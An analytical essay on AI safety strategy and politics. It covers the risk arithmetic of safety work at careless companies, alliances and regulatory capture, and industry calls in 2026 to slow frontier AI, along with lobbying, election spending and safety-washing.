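Suppose a careless company has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it continues, and the ten people can reduce this to 30 percent. Without them, there is a 10 percent chance that a frightening accident will make the company or a government stop in time, so the total risk is 36 percent. Even if their work removes any chance of stopping, the total risk with them is 30 percent, which is still lower. Their work would do harm only if it removed more than a 25 percent chance of stopping, because it reduces the risk by a quarter. If it reduced the risk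 by only a twentieth, it would do harm by removing more than a 5 percent chance of stopping. Safety work is therefore most harmful when it reassures people but does little to reduce the risk.

Nobody knows how likely such a stop is, and it might be as brief as OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026. A stop also gains little beyond some time if the company that takes the lead is just as reckless, and in that case almost any real reduction in risk is worth having. The worry is much more serious if a careful company is close behind, because the ten may be helping the worse company stay ahead.

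Planning for careless companies may also lower everyone's expectations of them. Shlegeris fears that thinking from the companies' point of view has made him focus too much on what people with little influence can do, and too little on how to change the companies' behaviour. He still thinks that measures a few insiders can take with few resources may matter a great deal, but he is less enthusiastic about this approach than he was in 2025 and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices. He has said that researchers know of about 40 measures, none very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem, but that he now expects companies to adopt far fewer of them than he once expected. If he is right, a new measure will help only if it requires far fewer resources than the existing ones.

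*Plan 1 and Plan 2* contrasts international efforts to stop the race with efforts to make the race turn out better. The writer doesn't think the two conflict, but believes that the second gets far more money, so even someone with more faith in it might do more good by supporting the first. The writer also warns that some people want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely, and predicts that they will find a reason not to support a halt if asked. One commenter thought that the wish to feel important or in control was a stronger temptation than money. Someone proud of being one of the ten could easily come to think like the people in the writer's warning.

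The ten can reduce these dangers by their choice of work. If they quietly repair every failure, managers and legislators will have no reason to expect a worse one. The same repairs also make a stop more likely if the ten keep records and show them to people who can slow the company down. A careless company will like this much less than quiet repairs, so the ten may have to decide which findings are worth losing their jobs over.

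## Whom should safety advocates work with, and whose support should they trust?

An employee who loses her job over a worrying test result needs somebody outside the company to act on the result. A legislator could call a hearing, a trade union could take up her case, or a rival company could tell a regulator how it handles the same danger. Few of them will act for the same reasons she did. The legislator may want votes, the union may want better pay, and the rival may want to embarrass a competitor.

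A campaign for a new law can take years, so advocates should consider how long each ally will have a reason to stay, as well as whether the ally is sincere. Suppose a campaign lasts three years, and a sincere chief executive has a 20 percent chance each year of changing his mind, losing his job or giving in to his investors. The chance that he still supports the law at the end is 51 percent. An insurer that pays for AI accidents cares only about its claims, but if it has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its interest in preventing accidents, the chance that it stays is 86 percent, which makes it the more dependable ally.

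Safety advocates can depend on a self-interested ally only where its interests match the public's. An insurer, for example, will back a law that makes accidents rarer, but it will be just as pleased with one that limits what victims can claim.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this kind of alliance its name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Parts of the United States banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally and had no legal competitors on Sundays. The alliance could work without the two groups meeting, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the ban and the bootleggers could reward politicians for keeping it.

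People who support a regulation on principle lose out when those who profit from it choose the details. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to require new coal-fired power plants to remove a set share of the sulphur from their emissions. In practice, they had to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the rule cost billions of dollars more than a simple limit on emissions, and that it could make the air dirtier in places because it gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running.

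A company can also profit from a rule that binds it, if the rule hurts its competitors more. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for such reasons. This is one route to regulatory capture. Capture can also happen when a regulator depends on companies for information, and perhaps for her next job, and gradually adopts their view of what is reasonable.

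Suppose a safety law costs every frontier developer $200 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for a challenger that takes in $1 billion. If the law stops the challenger from winning 1 percent of the large company's business, the large company keeps $500 million in revenue and is $300 million better off. It would lobby for the law even if it had no interest in safety. The state laws mostly exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, which protects small start-ups but not this challenger.

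A law that benefits a large company might also prevent a catastrophe, so the company's gain doesn't make the law bad. Advocates learn more from a law's individual clauses than from who gains from it. For example, a requirement to test whether AI models can help people make pathogens protects the public whoever else benefits, but a clause that lets companies choose their own auditors mainly protects companies.

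### The call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He later summarised the plan as three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

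Dario Amodei's rivals endorsed his call for a slowdown within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But Berkowitz pointed out that the companies still had to agree on what slowing down meant, and then do it.

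Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that other people in the industry questioned the motive. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told the companies to stop pretending that their motivation was purely altruistic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said the week before that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

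These critics also have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the companies it accused, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. If self-interest discredits one company's support for a rule, it also discredits another's opposition. Advocates and legislators should judge the rule on its merits, regardless of who supports or opposes it.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes a more specific charge by Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley, that the leading companies could freeze their lead by arranging a slowdown among themselves. This fits Anthropic well, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, as Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* It explains Musk's support less well, because his company was behind and a freeze would have kept it there. But all four companies were ahead of everyone else, and all had reason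 to fear a harsher law. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Sacks then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But even an altruistic company might not slow down alone, because in the race models doing so may give the lead to a less careful rival. Such a company could sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still refuse to go first.

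Companies that slow down together also risk antitrust lawsuits. Within a week of the essay, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which the plaintiffs said would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Antitrust law mainly restrains agreements between competitors, so it doesn't stop any company from slowing down by itself.

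### From a call to a delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from thieves and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

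UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving Anthropic's models to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, criticizes Anthropic's account of the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as an act of responsibility. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. He adds that the company's warnings often appear close to product launches and share sales. This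 is weak evidence that the timing is planned, because if a company has one such event a month, about two-thirds of all days fall within ten days of one.

A selfish company would also want to stop thieves from copying a model worth billions, so the delay is only weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. It does show that a company can slow down without a law requiring it. Amodei promised to wait longer if security wasn't good enough by January, and keeping that promise while a rival advanced would be stronger evidence.

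Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day with a memo proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal had no numerical limit, no timetable and nobody to enforce it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that large companies could absorb its fixed costs but the makers of small custom models could not. His objection would matter less under the kind of law Amodei wants, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

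### What companies ask legislators for

Advocates can learn more from what a company wants in a bill, because the bill might become law. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including a limit on the state's power to sue over careless practices before anyone was harmed. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

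Wiener's next bill was the milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules instead. Anthropic deserves some credit for its endorsement, but SB 53 required little more than it was already doing, and both companies were friendlier to the government when it demanded less of them.

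While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such opposition. Encode denied that Musk funded it. A company may reasonably ask who is behind a lawsuit, but that doesn't explain why it would need messages about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, who then led an OpenAI team concerned with the company's mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk.

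In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first, and no other agency could act alone. Companies could pay their own auditors. The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

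Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the least troublesome audit. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm its developer and the public, but the bill doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set stricter standards as AI improved. Hashim still prefers the bill to the rival FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

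The government's recent treatment of Anthropic gives the company both a self-interested and a public-spirited reason to want weak enforcement powers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the Trump administration followed the Pentagon ban by forcing the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable". Bullock thought even someone who took safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they expected a president to use those powers against a company the president disliked. That is a better argument for requiring a judge than for overriding the states, since having several enforcers itself protects against a hostile president.

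Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill translated months-old ideas and left out things the company wanted. In his statement, which thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces, he promised to revise the part on state law. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. So criticism changed Anthropic's stated position, whatever the company's motives. Advocates can check whether its lobbyists now ask for the same thing.

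### The rival funds

The industry also spent heavily on the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation. A network called Public First started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

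| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Donors include | Dario Amodei, $1 million | Greg Brockman, $25 million; the investor Marc Andreessen |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

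Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bores, the architect of New York's frontier AI law, lost the most important contest, a Democratic primary in that state, even though Public First outspent its rival nearly two to one. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won with Public First's help.

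Some donations are hard to reconcile with the donors' statements. Brockman helped pay for the campaign against Bores, and five months after the primary he signed OpenAI's memo on limits to superintelligence. He may sincerely want one federal rule instead of many state ones, but a fund that helps defeat the author of a safety law makes any rule less likely. Amodei's money helped elect Wiener, but Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden parts of the law Wiener wrote.

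Funding a candidate also doesn't guarantee his support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. The fund's spokesman had a better reason for confidence, because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can therefore block it.

### Does the safety community look power-hungry?

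Many people who distrust AI companies distrust safety advocates too. Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, offered an explanation in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, even if nobody in it is selfish. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants, and wants some research kept secret. Ngo thought it sought power more than most advocacy groups do because it focuses on results, feels that time is short and concentrates on elites.

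Outsiders can't easily tell such behaviour from ordinary ambition, so they resist it. Ngo thought this resistance included the movement for open-source AI, conspiratorial journalism and attacks on billionaire philanthropy. He expected the struggles to grow, and more ruthless players to join them, as more people realised that control over AI was valuable. He advised advocates to inform the public, support institutions that prevent concentrations of power, and care more about decision-makers' competence than about whether they already worry about AI. He also wanted people to stop thinking it was their job to ensure that everything goes well, because that belief tempts them to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

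The reaction to Amodei's essay fits Ngo's account. Gurley said that if anyone regulated AI, it couldn't be people the companies knew. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* linked METR, the evaluator Amodei favoured, to a funder co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but a reader who knows nothing else about these people will still notice the financial, professional and family ties among them.

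A later comment on Ngo's essay gave it little credit, arguing that American politics polarises almost any issue voters care about, however modestly advocates behave. If so, drawing attention to an issue can make a law harder to pass. Imagine a Senate divided evenly between two parties, with 30 members of one and 20 of the other in favour of an AI law. A loud campaign raises support in the first party to 48 and cuts it in the second to 5. The law has gained three votes but is still seven short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and at least five of those seven must come from the party that has turned against it.

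Resistance to power also hurts safety advocates' opponents. Leading the Future's role in defeating Bores mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit. Ngo accepted that getting anything done takes some power, and his advice is most useful for deciding how to use it. A proposal that only the safety community's allies could administer safely will frighten everyone else, with good reason, because someone else may be administering it after the next election.

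### Allies inside and outside the companies

Working with one company can also influence others. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate to please their new employer. The more serious objection is that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to set the example, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Advocates can praise and spread a practice without helping the company get further ahead.

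Other advocates prefer to oppose companies openly. According to Tech Trenches, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe company, and more than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office. Such campaigns probably hurt Anthropic more than they would hurt a company with no reputation for safety, because Anthropic recruits people partly on that reputation. That gives critics leverage, but it could also lead companies to promise nothing. Critics can avoid this by judging every company on the same conduct, such as what it tells evaluators or asks of legislators, whether or not it claims to be responsible.

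Employees can put pressure on a company without depending on its leaders' goodwill. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, which several of those companies opposed. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on pacing automated AI development. Amodei used almost the same phrase as his title two months later, although outsiders cannot tell whether the letter influenced him.

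Signing carries little risk when a thousand colleagues also sign, so the letter is weaker evidence of commitment than a resignation. It is useful because employees learn how many others agree with them. If replacing an engineer costs a company $5 million in pay and delay, it can ignore one who threatens to leave. If 300 make the threat together, the cost is $1.5 billion, and a selfish company will abandon any plan worth less than that. Brockman's second donation was probably worth far less to OpenAI than its employees' goodwill, but it would be much harder to make the company give up its best model.

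It may soon be possible to test this. Ya Libnan relays a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's employees also hold shares that now trade publicly. Employees who keep their shares may lose money if a warning frightens investors, so those who sell have less to lose by speaking out.

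The largest group of possible allies has no connection to the AI companies. In a November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Most people have more immediate worries than extinction, such as jobs, electricity bills or their children's chatbots. Some of these concerns should last as long as the industry does, since more workers will be angry as AI replaces more of them.

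Groups that oppose the same AI company may still want different policies. A city that blocks a data centre protects its own water and power supply, but the company can build somewhere else. If the company offers to pay for a new power plant, the neighbours may reasonably accept and drop their opposition. A union might settle for a promise not to dismiss its members. Safety advocates who join such a coalition should ask for something the others also want for their own reasons, such as protection for whistleblowers or public reports of serious failures. They will also need to support some of the others' demands in return.

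### What friendship and hostility cost

An advocate who treats every company as an enemy loses information. METR's work inside Anthropic led to a November report that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from its own AI. Legislators considering a speed limit need such measurements, and an organisation that Anthropic saw as hostile would have struggled to get them. Even METR's access had limits, since Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

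Hostility can also make a company's worried employees stop talking to outsiders or defend an employer they had been criticising. It does the most damage if the advocates are wrong about the company. Suppose a company would disclose 60 percent of serious dangers to friendly researchers and 10 percent to hostile ones. If friendly researchers publish half of what they learn because they fear losing access, the public learns of 30 percent of the dangers, compared with 10 percent if hostile researchers publish everything. But if friendship makes researchers so cautious that they publish only a tenth of what they learn, the public learns of 6 percent, which is less than it would learn from the hostile ones.

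Such caution needn't be dishonest. Researchers who accept free computing credits, hope for a job or like the people they work with may become slower to believe the worst of a company. Olson notes that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company meanwhile gains a reputation it may not deserve. Critics call it *safety-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company uses safety work to win trust without making anyone much safer.

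Honest researchers can contribute to safety-washing by accident. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable. A company can then claim progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Outside researchers can guard against this by checking whether a score improved more than the model's general ability would predict.

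Some organisations can also work inside AI companies while others, with separate staff and donors, campaign against them. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights groups received more money from outside donors as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. AI companies may likewise be more willing to give polite evaluators access when the alternative is a hostile campaign. This division of roles works only if outsiders can tell the groups apart, which is hard when they share funders and former colleagues.

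Criticizing a company doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with it. Anthropic gave METR access eight months after the February risk report that METR had criticized. An evaluator should still keep enough other funding and work to survive losing the company's goodwill, because its next criticism may concern a model that Anthropic wants to release.
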